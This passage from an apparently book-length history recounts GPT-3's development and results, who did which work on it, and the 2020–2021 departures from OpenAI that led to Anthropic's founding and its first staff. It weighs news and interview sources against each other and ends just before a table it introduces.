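The team also tried to remove from the training data any text that appeared in the tests they planned to use, since a model trained on the answers can score well without the skill being tested. A bug left some overlaps in, and training was too expensive to repeat. The team measured the effect of the overlaps and concluded that it was small on most tests. They omitted results that the overlaps might have inflated, or marked them with an asterisk.

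### Learning from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of examples of that task. This changes the model's parameters and produces a specialised copy. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text given to the model, without changing its parameters.

In one test, the prompt listed words with stray characters inserted, each followed by the correct word, and ended with a new garbled word, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The pattern made the model likely to continue with "succession". GPT-3 solved about 67% of these puzzles with 100 examples, 45% with one, and 8% with instructions alone.

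Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. They suggested that a model picks up the ability because ordinary text is full of repeated patterns, and spotting them helps it predict the next word. They left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or recognised tasks from its training. The puzzles are some evidence for learning, because few web pages contain anything like them.

The table compares GPT-3's accuracy with no examples, one example and several. The last column gives the best earlier result, or the human average for the analogies.

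| Test | None | One | Several | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76% | 73% | 86% | 68% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64% | 68% | 71% | 68%, by a system that could look things up |
| Real search questions (Natural Questions) | 15% | 23% | 30% | 45%, by a system that could look things up |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 54% | 59% | 65% | 57%, average applicant |

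Performance on arithmetic improved most abruptly with model size. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Kaplan's team had warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide jumps like this one. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions turned up in a search of GPT-3's training data, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggested that it was attempting the calculation.

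GPT-3 could almost never reverse the letters of a word, and it did poorly at determining whether one sentence followed from another.

Askell and Girish Sastry, another policy researcher, tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news stories from real ones. They gave GPT-3 and smaller models 25 headlines from a news site, and a program selected the outputs so that nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans per model then judged a mixture of real and generated articles of around 200 words. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3 (guessing would give 50%). This was a better test than the earlier GPT-2 survey, which had included no real articles for comparison. The result was also more worrying than anything OpenAI had found before it released GPT-2, although the test covered only short articles and one set of longer ones, about 500 words each.

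Clark's group looked for bias by having the model complete hundreds of phrases such as "She was very". The model described women by their appearance more often than it did men. It also associated Islam with terrorism more than it did other religions, and in five of seven model sizes it used more negative words about Black people than about any other racial group. The researchers called this analysis preliminary and did not include a remedy.

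### Who did what

OpenAI's press statement for the NeurIPS conference in December 2020, which has the same title as the paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, lists the job of each of the 31 authors. The table shows those descriptions alongside the paper's own list of contributions.

| Person | Main work on GPT-3 | Job in late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Designed and led the research, helped write the training system and ran training experiments | Vice president of research |
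| Tom Brown | Built the large models and training system with six others, ran training experiments | Researcher on efficient scaling |
| Ben Mann | Did the same engineering work as Brown, prepared the data with Radford | Software engineer for data and infrastructure |
| Jared Kaplan | Predicted with McCandlish that a giant model would keep improving, studied how models learn from prompts | Research consultant, physics professor |
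| Sam McCandlish | Worked with Kaplan on both, led the analysis of scaling | Leader of a team on the science of scaling |
| Jack Clark | Led the analysis of ethical impacts and advised five researchers on it | Policy director |
| Amanda Askell | Ran the tests with human readers alongside Sastry | Research scientist, evaluating AI systems |

In the statement, OpenAI itself called Kaplan a research consultant, which settles the question of his title. The statement also shows that Amodei was still writing code while a vice president.

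Another 24 people share the credit for GPT-3. Radford was the first to show that language models could learn from examples in a prompt. Prafulla Dhariwal wrote an early version of the code and found ways to save memory, and six engineers tuned OpenAI's computing clusters. But the list of contributions uses the word "led" for only three people, Amodei, McCandlish and Clark, and all three left to start Anthropic.

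### Tom Brown and Ben Mann

People commonly call Brown the engineering lead on GPT-3. The paper's list of contributions doesn't use that title, but it puts him first among both the people who built the models and those who ran the training experiments. He is also listed first of the four authors who contributed equally, ahead of Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah.

According to a summary of his interview with The Lightcone, Brown studied machine learning on his own for six months after leaving Grouper, then got into OpenAI by offering to help with engineering, such as software for training AI programs on the game StarCraft. By the same account, he was central to GPT-3's move from TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to graphics processors like the V100. The model was too large for the memory of any one chip, so the engineers had to split it across many, dividing up both the layers and the calculations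 inside each layer.

In a clip from an August 2020 talk, published as CEOInterviews' *Tom Brown on costs*, Brown called GPT-3 "incredibly expensive and inconvenient" both to train and to run. According to the description of the full talk, CEOInterviews' *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, he also asked for more research on making such models interpretable and robust.

Mann had a more varied career before OpenAI. The Org's profile, *Benjamin Mann*, lists a 2011 computer science degree from Columbia, a start-up he founded, a senior engineering job at Google, and time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the long-term dangers of AI. The profile still shows him working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is at least partly out of date.

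In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a machine-made transcript of a podcast interview, Mann said he decided to join OpenAI in about 2016, as soon as he had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He remembered a tiny laboratory where "Elon was there and Sam wasn't really there". That sounds like 2017 or earlier, because Musk left the board in 2018, but Mann is usually said to have joined in 2019. He may have been describing OpenAI when he first became interested in it, before he joined.

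Mann said he gave Microsoft demonstrations that helped OpenAI raise $1 billion from the company. Microsoft announced that investment in July 2019, so if he remembers correctly, he was at OpenAI by the middle of that year. GPT-3 did not exist yet, so he must have shown an earlier model. After GPT-3 was finished, he helped transfer it to Microsoft's systems so that Microsoft could run it for customers. Mann therefore worked on the commercial side of GPT-3 as well as the research, which does not fit well with the idea that the people who left OpenAI were all safety researchers.

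### Were they OpenAI's safety people?

That idea is widespread. The pods.ee listing for the podcast episode *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars* describes Mann leaving OpenAI "with the entire safety team". In the interview, Mann made the narrower claim that the group was "basically the leads of all safety teams at OpenAI".

The listing is wrong. Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper with Mann, had jobs closer to safety than his. Ziegler built ways for people to align powerful AI systems, and Wu trained language models to learn from human feedback. Neither they nor Christiano, the main author of the work on learning from human preferences, co-founded Anthropic.

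Mann's version is closer to the truth. Dario Amodei had started the safety team and, by his own account, later built and led several teams working on long-term safety, covering interpretability and human preferences. Daniela Amodei, Olah and McCandlish had also held leading roles in safety. Clark ran policy, which was related to safety but separate from it.

The label suits Brown, Kaplan and Mann less well. Brown had done safety research earlier, but by 2020 his job was to make scaling efficient. Kaplan's research was about scaling from the start. Calling Dario Amodei "the former head of safety" is also incomplete, because he spent much of his last two years at OpenAI building its most capable models. In its press statement, OpenAI described his work more fairly as being on "large language models and safety techniques".

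At the time, some of the keenest supporters of scaling at OpenAI worked on safety. The GPT-3 paper thanks Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both safety researchers, for early discussions about scaling language models. Hao reports that when Irving moved to DeepMind in October 2019, he circulated a memo there in favour of making such models larger.

### Did they mainly advance capabilities?

Critics in the AI safety community consider that overlap the problem. They argue that Amodei and his colleagues brought powerful AI closer by scaling GPT so fast, then published enough for competitors to copy them. The critics think researchers who feared the technology should have tried to slow it down, or at least kept the scaling laws private.

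Hao's reporting provides some of the best evidence for this. After OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to combine their computing power and train one giant model. DeepMind put more resources into language models, researchers at Meta asked their managers for the same, and interest grew in China. But Google's leaders did not take up Dean's proposal, and Meta's researchers got little help. Most of the industry changed course only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

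One defence is that somebody else would soon have built a model like GPT-3. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Microsoft's was eleven times the size of GPT-2 and came about a year later, and another year at that pace would have produced a model the size of GPT-3. Critics reply that the final step to GPT-3's size was by far the most expensive, and that even after seeing GPT-3, Google's leaders were unwilling to pay for a competitor. So the defence is plausible for a model of 30 or 50 billion parameters, but weaker for one with GPT-3's 175 billion.

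Another argument, common at OpenAI in its early years, was that using the available chips early makes progress more gradual. If researchers hold back while chips keep improving, they create a "hardware overhang", and somebody may later scale up suddenly, leaving everyone else less time to adapt. Christiano has since written that he thinks this effect was real and probably outweighed the safety research a slower pace would have allowed. His critics answer that buying more chips also causes manufacturers to build more, so the overhang may not shrink, and that any company could use the argument to excuse racing ahead.

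The founders' main reply is that safety research needs large models, a view they held before they had a company to defend. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". In 2025, Mann gave the example of debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge which is right. He said researchers at OpenAI had tried it and got basically no results because the models were too weak, but that the same technique now works. He gave no figures to show that it works, and he was speaking as a co-founder of a company that sells large models. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have tested debate on a model that became incoherent after a page.

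Some safety research did not need large models. Olah's team made its discoveries in an image classifier far smaller than GPT-3, and Christiano's method worked on simulated robots. Research on systems that understand language needed scale the most. It also mattered most for later chat assistants, partly because OpenAI had made language models the leading kind of AI.

The reply also justifies building a large model better than it justifies publishing how to build one. According to Hao, Amodei planned to scale as fast as possible and not release the model immediately, so that OpenAI would have time to make it safe before others caught up. The paper gave away some of that lead by describing the model's dimensions, its mixture of training data and how performance improved with size. Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Clark and Askell all helped to write it, so they share responsibility for that.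 They had less say over OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 within weeks of publication, because none of them sat on its board.

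## Leaving OpenAI, December 2020 to early 2021

In late 2020, while the pandemic kept OpenAI's staff at home, a group formed around Dario Amodei to start its own company. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026 that Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations, with the help of lawyers. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished their article.

Kevin Roose described the same period in The Atlantic that September, after interviewing more than 150 people and obtaining internal emails and chats. According to *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), a retelling of Roose's article by the Chinese technology site 量子位, seven people had already been planning in a secret Slack channel. They discussed which researchers to bring, where to get money, how many graphics processors they would need and what to call the company. They called the talks with OpenAI "The Divorce". The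 two sides discussed how many employees the group could take, how long each side would avoid hiring from the other, whether the leavers could keep internal research material, and whether either side could publicly criticise the other.

### The staff meeting and the announcement

OpenAI's staff heard the news at a company-wide video meeting in December. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another Chinese retelling of Roose's reporting, says that in the last few minutes Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and then seven screens went black. OpenAI had removed Dario Amodei and six colleagues from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

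OpenAI's account of the meeting is friendlier. In it, Amodei thanks Altman and everyone else, says he is proud of their work, and tells the staff that they all "share the same goal" of safe artificial general intelligence. Both accounts can be true, because companies often cut off people who are leaving to start a competitor and rarely mention it in a farewell notice.

OpenAI publicly announced Amodei's departure on 29 December, writing that he and his colleagues were planning "a new project", which "will probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished Amodei and "his co-founders" well, so OpenAI evidently knew that they were founding an organisation.

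OpenAI also announced its own changes, meant to bring "greater focus on the integration of research, product, and safety". The main one was Murati's promotion. OpenAI praised her leadership during the launch of its API, and Altman said that making AI safer would be a key part of her new job. Murati argued that using the models carefully in everyday products would let OpenAI "gain experience with safe deployment". Those leaving planned to do less product work, while OpenAI put its research under the executive who had helped launch its first product. The two sides had different ideas about how a laboratory learns to make AI safe, though OpenAI mentioned no disagreement in its notice.

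### Who left when

OpenAI named only Dario Amodei as leaving. For the others, the best record from the time is *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong where readers collected news of departures. They noted that Clark and Olah had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, reported that Brown, McCandlish, Mann and Tom Henighan, another author of the GPT-3 paper, had also left. Another reader looked up the LinkedIn profiles of Daniela Amodei, Askell and Nicholas Joseph.

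| Person | Left OpenAI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | December 2020 | OpenAI's notice |
| Jack Clark | December 2020 | Announcement on Twitter, Roose's account of the meeting |
| Chris Olah | December 2020 | Announcement on Twitter |
| Daniela Amodei | December 2020 | LinkedIn profile |
| Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish | Probably December 2020 | Gwern's report, Roose's account of the meeting |
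| Jared Kaplan | Probably December 2020 | Roose's account of the meeting |
| Ben Mann, Tom Henighan | Around the turn of the year | Gwern's report |
| Nicholas Joseph | January 2021 | LinkedIn profile |
| Paul Christiano | End of January 2021 | Christiano's own account |
| Amanda Askell | February 2021 | LinkedIn profile |

The entries that rely on Roose assume that the seven people in the video meeting were the seven founders. 龙 writes that those seven founded Anthropic, and the year matches The Information's organisation chart. Kaplan's entry is the weakest because nobody in the thread mentioned him. He was a consultant, so he may never have had a formal last day.

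The LinkedIn dates are approximate too. People enter the month themselves, and someone who resigned in December could reasonably put January or February if the job ended then. Askell's later date therefore doesn't prove that she decided to leave later than the others.

### Seven, eleven or nearly a dozen

The published counts differ mainly because they cover different groups. OpenAI's "handful" meant the colleagues planning the new project with Dario Amodei in late December. Seven is the number of founders and, in Roose's account, the number of people OpenAI cut off during the meeting. That count excludes Mann and everyone who joined the new company as an ordinary employee.

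The count of eleven comes from AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The article appeared on 2 June 2021, five days after Anthropic (2021) introduced Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. The eleven are the two Amodeis, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Joseph, McCandlish, Mann, Kamal Ndousse and Catherine Olsson.

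Two of the seven founders, Kaplan and Olah, are missing from that list. The site seems to have looked for employees whose jobs were publicly listed, which would miss a professor with a consultancy and anyone who hadn't updated a profile. Adding Kaplan and Olah brings the total to thirteen.

Hagey and Jin count the Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees". If that means ten or eleven others, the total is twelve or thirteen, which agrees well with the corrected list. The exact number depends on whether everyone on the list came straight from OpenAI. AI Business found that most of them had left their previous workplace between December and January, but its headline counts every former OpenAI employee as part of the breakaway, which would include anyone who had left OpenAI years before the split.

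eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* gives the highest count, fourteen, saying that Dario Amodei left in 2021 with Daniela and "a dozen other" employees. The article retells the Journal's story, so the writer probably rounded up "nearly a dozen". The year is wrong for Dario, though some of those who followed him did leave in 2021.

### Paul Christiano and the alignment team

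Some people left OpenAI that winter without joining Anthropic. The most prominent was Christiano, the main author of the work on learning from human preferences, who left at the end of January 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on how to make AI systems try to do what people want, and was at first its only member. Jacob Jackson left to work on his own project, same.energy.

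LessWrong readers asked Christiano in spring 2021 why so many people had left OpenAI at once. He replied in *AMA* that he mainly wanted to do more theoretical work, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He said he would probably have moved sooner, but Geoffrey Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team.

He also said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, so he had less reason to stay and more reason to be somewhere he could talk to people outside. The departures had already forced changes in OpenAI's safety work, and it felt like a good time to change his team's management too, though he admitted this might have been a rationalisation.

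Christiano was reluctant to speak for the others, but he did not present his own exit as a protest. He was still tentatively "pretty enthusiastic" about OpenAI's practical work on alignment and thought it a good place to do that kind of research. Some of the forum's readers disagreed. One took the departures of Dario Amodei, Clark and Olah as a sign that OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, and another wondered what alignment research remained there. Christiano knew the work much better than they did, so his opinion is the best evidence from the time that a researcher who cared about safety could reasonably have stayed.

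The OpenAI Foundation credits Christiano with leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. By his own account, he took over managing the team only when Irving left, which Hao dates to October 2019. The Foundation may mean that he set the research direction before he managed the team.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 preferences paper, led the alignment team after him. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), so the team had no permanent head for a few months at most.

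### The founders' explanation

In a video interview in March 2022, Dario and Daniela Amodei explained the split without criticising anybody. *Anthropic AI* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes the main passages. Dario said the group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling and safety together, inside a larger organisation. They eventually decided they wanted an organisation devoted entirely to this bet, which could make all its strategic decisions around it. Daniela said they wanted to bring the group together to build AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on.

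OpenAI's leaders had already accepted much of this bet when they backed GPT-3, but Dario Amodei did not have the final say over the company's partners, its products or the people above him, so even this polite explanation is partly about who was in charge.

Roose's reporting is much blunter about Amodei's opinion of those people. In 龙's retelling, Amodei considered Altman a two-faced manipulator and Brockman power-hungry and reckless. An unnamed person who had spoken with Amodei said he regarded OpenAI as a farce run by people without integrity, though such descriptions easily become more colourful over the years. In a Slack message to Anthropic's staff in 2026, Amodei wrote of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". He wrote it during another dispute with OpenAI, so the message is better evidence that the distrust lasted than of how strong it was in 2020.

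Amodei's notes are closer to the events. He began recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. For example, while OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with selected customers, he asked Altman for the list of approved customers. Altman sent one, and Amodei said he later found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos by Amodei, Sutskever and others for an investigation in The New Yorker in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Such notes are usually more reliable than memory, but these come from one side of a dispute.

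*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's *Empire of AI*, connects this distrust with safety. In Hao's account, the founders disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so behaviour such as telling people what they wanted to hear seemed to him a danger to everyone when it came from the person running the laboratory, rather than ordinary corporate manoeuvring.

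### The Microsoft deal

The first press account gave a more commercial reason for the split. In the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, Waters and Kruppa (2021) cited two unnamed people familiar with the split, who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles, quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that after taking so much money OpenAI had to generate a return and had become "more corporate".

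The New Yorker later reported that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal. The first was to protect the merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence more safely. According to the magazine, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

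The provision mattered because a merger was the most likely way for OpenAI to keep its promise. If a safer laboratory took the lead, Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from joining it. In Roose's version, again as 龙 retells it, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept the protection Amodei wanted. This seems to differ from the account in which Altman agreed to it and then denied the conflict, but the two conversations may have taken place at different stages of the negotiations.

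The deal clearly damaged Amodei's trust in Altman, but it doesn't explain why he left when he did. Microsoft announced its investment in July 2019, and Amodei stayed for another 17 months, during which he accepted a promotion and trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's chips. Mann, who also left, says he had helped to win the investment. Amodei's known objection was to the terms of the deal and how Altman handled them, and the Financial Times' phrase "differences over the group's direction" is broad enough to cover that.

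### Brockman, credit and control

Hagey and Jin put much more weight on personal conflict, especially between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman. They rely on anonymous interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, though a few details come from documents.

Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman first argued about how to handle AI in early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. Amodei and his sister Daniela shared a house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé. Brockman, who knew Daniela from Stripe, often visited. He thought AI's developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei thought they should tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast the technology was developing. Brockman later saw this conversation as an early sign of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

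In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee's contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. One of those dismissed later co-founded Anthropic. Hagey and Jin don't name this person, but it was probably Brown, the only one of the seven founders who left OpenAI that year.

That autumn Amodei hired a policy adviser, who suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the work of AI companies and eventually bring in the US government. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman took this as a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would amount to treason, and he considered quitting. Five people told Roose about an auction among governments that Brockman and Sutskever had devised,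 known at OpenAI as the "Countries Plan".

OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling the technology to any country. Amodei warned Brockman, Sutskever and others in a December 2017 email that their plan could intensify an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The email is good evidence that some such plan existed and that he objected to it at the time. But the quoted passage doesn't mention a sale, so that claim depends on people's memories.

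After Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei agreed to stay if neither of them would be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the pair they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. (eWeek's summary reads as though they could fire Amodei, which would be a different grievance.)

The next fight was about who would work on language models. Brockman wanted to join the research. Dario Amodei, by then research director, refused. Daniela Amodei was leading the language project with Radford, and when Altman asked her to make room for Brockman, she offered to step down instead. At a staff meeting, Dario said that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. This mortified Radford, who felt the executives were using his preferences in their own quarrel. Altman and Brockman eventually gave way.

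Dario Amodei also felt that he didn't get enough credit. He complained that Altman played down his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman had discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast despite contributing less to it than he had. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to discover that the slide was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had invited him to. When Altman made Amodei vice president in November 2019, Altman told the board in an email that Amodei would report directly to him and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, according to the email, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

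This truce lasted a few months. Altman then called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, a charge made more pointed by the board seat held by Daniela's husband, Karnofsky. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela fetched the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout. He told The New Yorker that he did not remember it quite this way and had accused them only of "political behavior".

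By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman, who had recruited Daniela to OpenAI, accused her of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman read the review in advance and called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw it.

### What would have kept him

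Near the end, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

Sutskever described harsher conditions under oath in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* includes questions about a memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, in which he criticised Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he didn't know the conditions precisely but thought they were unfair, and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

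As chief scientist, Sutskever would have lost much of his authority if Dario Amodei had taken charge of all research. Yet he agreed with one of the Amodeis' main complaints about Altman. In the same memo, he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other, citing Daniela Amodei and Murati as one example. He had heard that example from Murati, and he told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

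Amodei's known conditions concerned his own position and Brockman's, not safety, which could suggest that his motives were personal. But he believed that Altman had already agreed to one safety demand and then broken the agreement. On that view, he would have had little reason to trust another promise from Altman, and only a change in who held power would have helped, which is a good reason to want to report to the board. Refusing to work with Brockman fits a personal quarrel better, although Amodei also thought him reckless. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes that Hagey found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation alongside the personal one.

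In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, which fits OpenAI's remark that the new project would do more research and less product development. He was therefore not against selling AI, although people sometimes assume he was because of the Microsoft story.

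### Why the others followed

Nearly all of these stories are about the Amodeis, Altman and Brockman. Why the others left is much less clear. Contrary Research names Clark and Olah among the people at OpenAI who feared "industrial capture", by which it means OpenAI monopolising AI. Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Mann hardly appear in the reports of the quarrels, and they may have cared more about the research they wanted to do than about disputes such as the one over who had met Obama.

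The other five co-founders also had a simpler reason to leave. They had all worked under one or both of the Amodeis, and staying would have meant losing their managers and many of their closest colleagues. Christiano found that he valued being at OpenAI less once the people he talked to had left.

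## 2021: the new company, its first jobs and its early joiners

The founders incorporated Anthropic in Delaware on 26 January 2021, a few weeks after most of them had left OpenAI. They said little about it in public until 28 May, when Daniela Amodei announced the company on Twitter. That is probably why the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's site, gives May 2021 as the founding date. Anthropic dates its founding to "the beginning of 2021".

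Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It can sell shares and make profits like any other company, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found copies of the charter documents. In the 2021 version, the purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed that wording to "the long term benefit of humanity".

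Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no controlling charity and no cap on investors' returns. Its legal form, a public benefit corporation, restrains it less, because directors have wide discretion in balancing profit against public benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them over it.

Anthropic announced in May that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other named investors were James McClave, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The round was almost as large as the total OpenAI's nonprofit had received since 2015, about $133 million. At least some of the investors shared the founders' worries about AI safety. Tallinn and Moskovitz had both funded research on it for years, and Moskovitz's fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

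The company planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing. Dario Amodei said it would build more capable and reliable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people", but would focus on research for now. In his last memo at OpenAI, he had recommended a similar mix of mostly public good with some business.

### First jobs

Anthropic's announcement gives only two titles, chief executive for Dario Amodei and president for Daniela. Both still held those titles in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares. No formal titles from 2021 have turned up for the other founders or for Mann, but their work is easier to establish. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) was Anthropic's first published research on making a language model behave well, and it includes a statement of who did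 what.

| Person | Last work at OpenAI | Work at Anthropic in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Ran research as a vice president | Chief executive, advised on research |
| Daniela Amodei | Ran safety and policy as a vice president | President |
| Tom Brown | Made large-scale training more efficient | Led work on the training system with McCandlish |
| Jack Clark | Directed policy | Policy, advised on research |
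| Jared Kaplan | Studied scaling as a consultant | Conceived and led the project on the assistant |
| Sam McCandlish | Led a team on the science of scaling | Led the training of the basic language models, coordinated engineering with research |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability, mostly on image models | Led interpretability on language models |
| Ben Mann | Built data and infrastructure software | Led data collection, built most of the chat interface |

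Brown and McCandlish continued much the same work, but they now had to build a training system without OpenAI's software or engineers. Mann had prepared GPT-3's training text with Radford, and at Anthropic he was again in charge of gathering text and code. His interface, which was a newer kind of work for him, showed people two answers from a model and had them choose one, so that the company could collect the comparisons its research needed.

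Kaplan's work changed more. At OpenAI he had measured how a model's loss falls as the model grows. He was now trying to make models behave well, although he still did this largely by plotting results against model size. He also seems to have been more than a consultant by this time, since the December 2021 paper gives him an Anthropic e-mail address and lists him only at Anthropic, no longer at Johns Hopkins.

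As a vice president at OpenAI, Dario Amodei still wrote code for GPT-3. As Anthropic's chief executive, he contributed "expertise and advice" to the assistant paper, as did Clark and Olah. Daniela Amodei is not listed as an author but is thanked in it for her support.

Both research papers that Anthropic published that December list the same six people last, all the founders except Daniela Amodei, and list Mann earlier, among the staff. This may be because Mann did more of the hands-on work than most of the six. But Kaplan led the whole project on the assistant and is still listed at the end with the other founders, so the company may already have been treating Mann differently.

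### The early joiners

The assistant paper has 22 authors, and its author list is a good guide to Anthropic's technical staff at the end of its first year. Thirteen of the 22 had worked or trained at OpenAI: six founders, Mann, and six early joiners.

| Early joiner | Connection with OpenAI | Work at Anthropic in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Policy team, GPT-3 author | Defined the assistant's aims, ran the first tests with people |
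| Tom Henighan | Author on scaling laws and GPT-3 | Managed the research computers, helped build the training system |
| Nicholas Joseph | Left in January 2021 | Built and maintained the training system |
| Danny Hernandez | Studied trends in AI computing | Led research on data quality |
| Catherine Olsson | Early employee who left years before the split | Helped write the assistant's prompt, studied neurons and attention |
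| Kamal Ndousse | Member of its 2020 scholars programme | Helped with the training system |

AI Business left Hernandez off its June 2021 list of eleven former OpenAI employees, although he had written OpenAI's 2018 analysis of computing power with Dario Amodei. That analysis produced the 300,000-fold growth figure that Clark later gave Congress. The list included Olsson, but she had left OpenAI for Google Brain, where she worked with Brown, and then moved to Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic.

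Including Daniela Amodei, the total is fourteen. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported in June that around 12 other research alumni of OpenAI had joined the two Amodeis, also about fourteen in total. The match may be partly coincidence, since Hernandez could have arrived after June. If Olsson doesn't count, at most thirteen people came straight from OpenAI.

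The other nine authors had no known job at OpenAI: Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli, Andy Jones, Nova DasSarma, Nelson Elhage, Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Jackson Kernion. Elhage had been an engineer at Stripe, where Daniela Amodei used to work, and Bai had been a theoretical physicist, like Kaplan and McCandlish. Jones had published his own study of scaling laws, using a board game, earlier that year.

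These newcomers did a lot of the research. The paper lists six core research contributors, and four (Bai, Chen, Drain and Ganguli) came from outside OpenAI. Bai and Chen ran most of the experiments on its central question. Former OpenAI people led Anthropic and built most of its infrastructure, but the company was hiring capable researchers from elsewhere within months of its founding.

### How many authors moved

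The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, including all ten from the 2020 scaling-laws paper. Eight of the 31 were at Anthropic by the end of 2021. The table adds three other papers by the founders for comparison.

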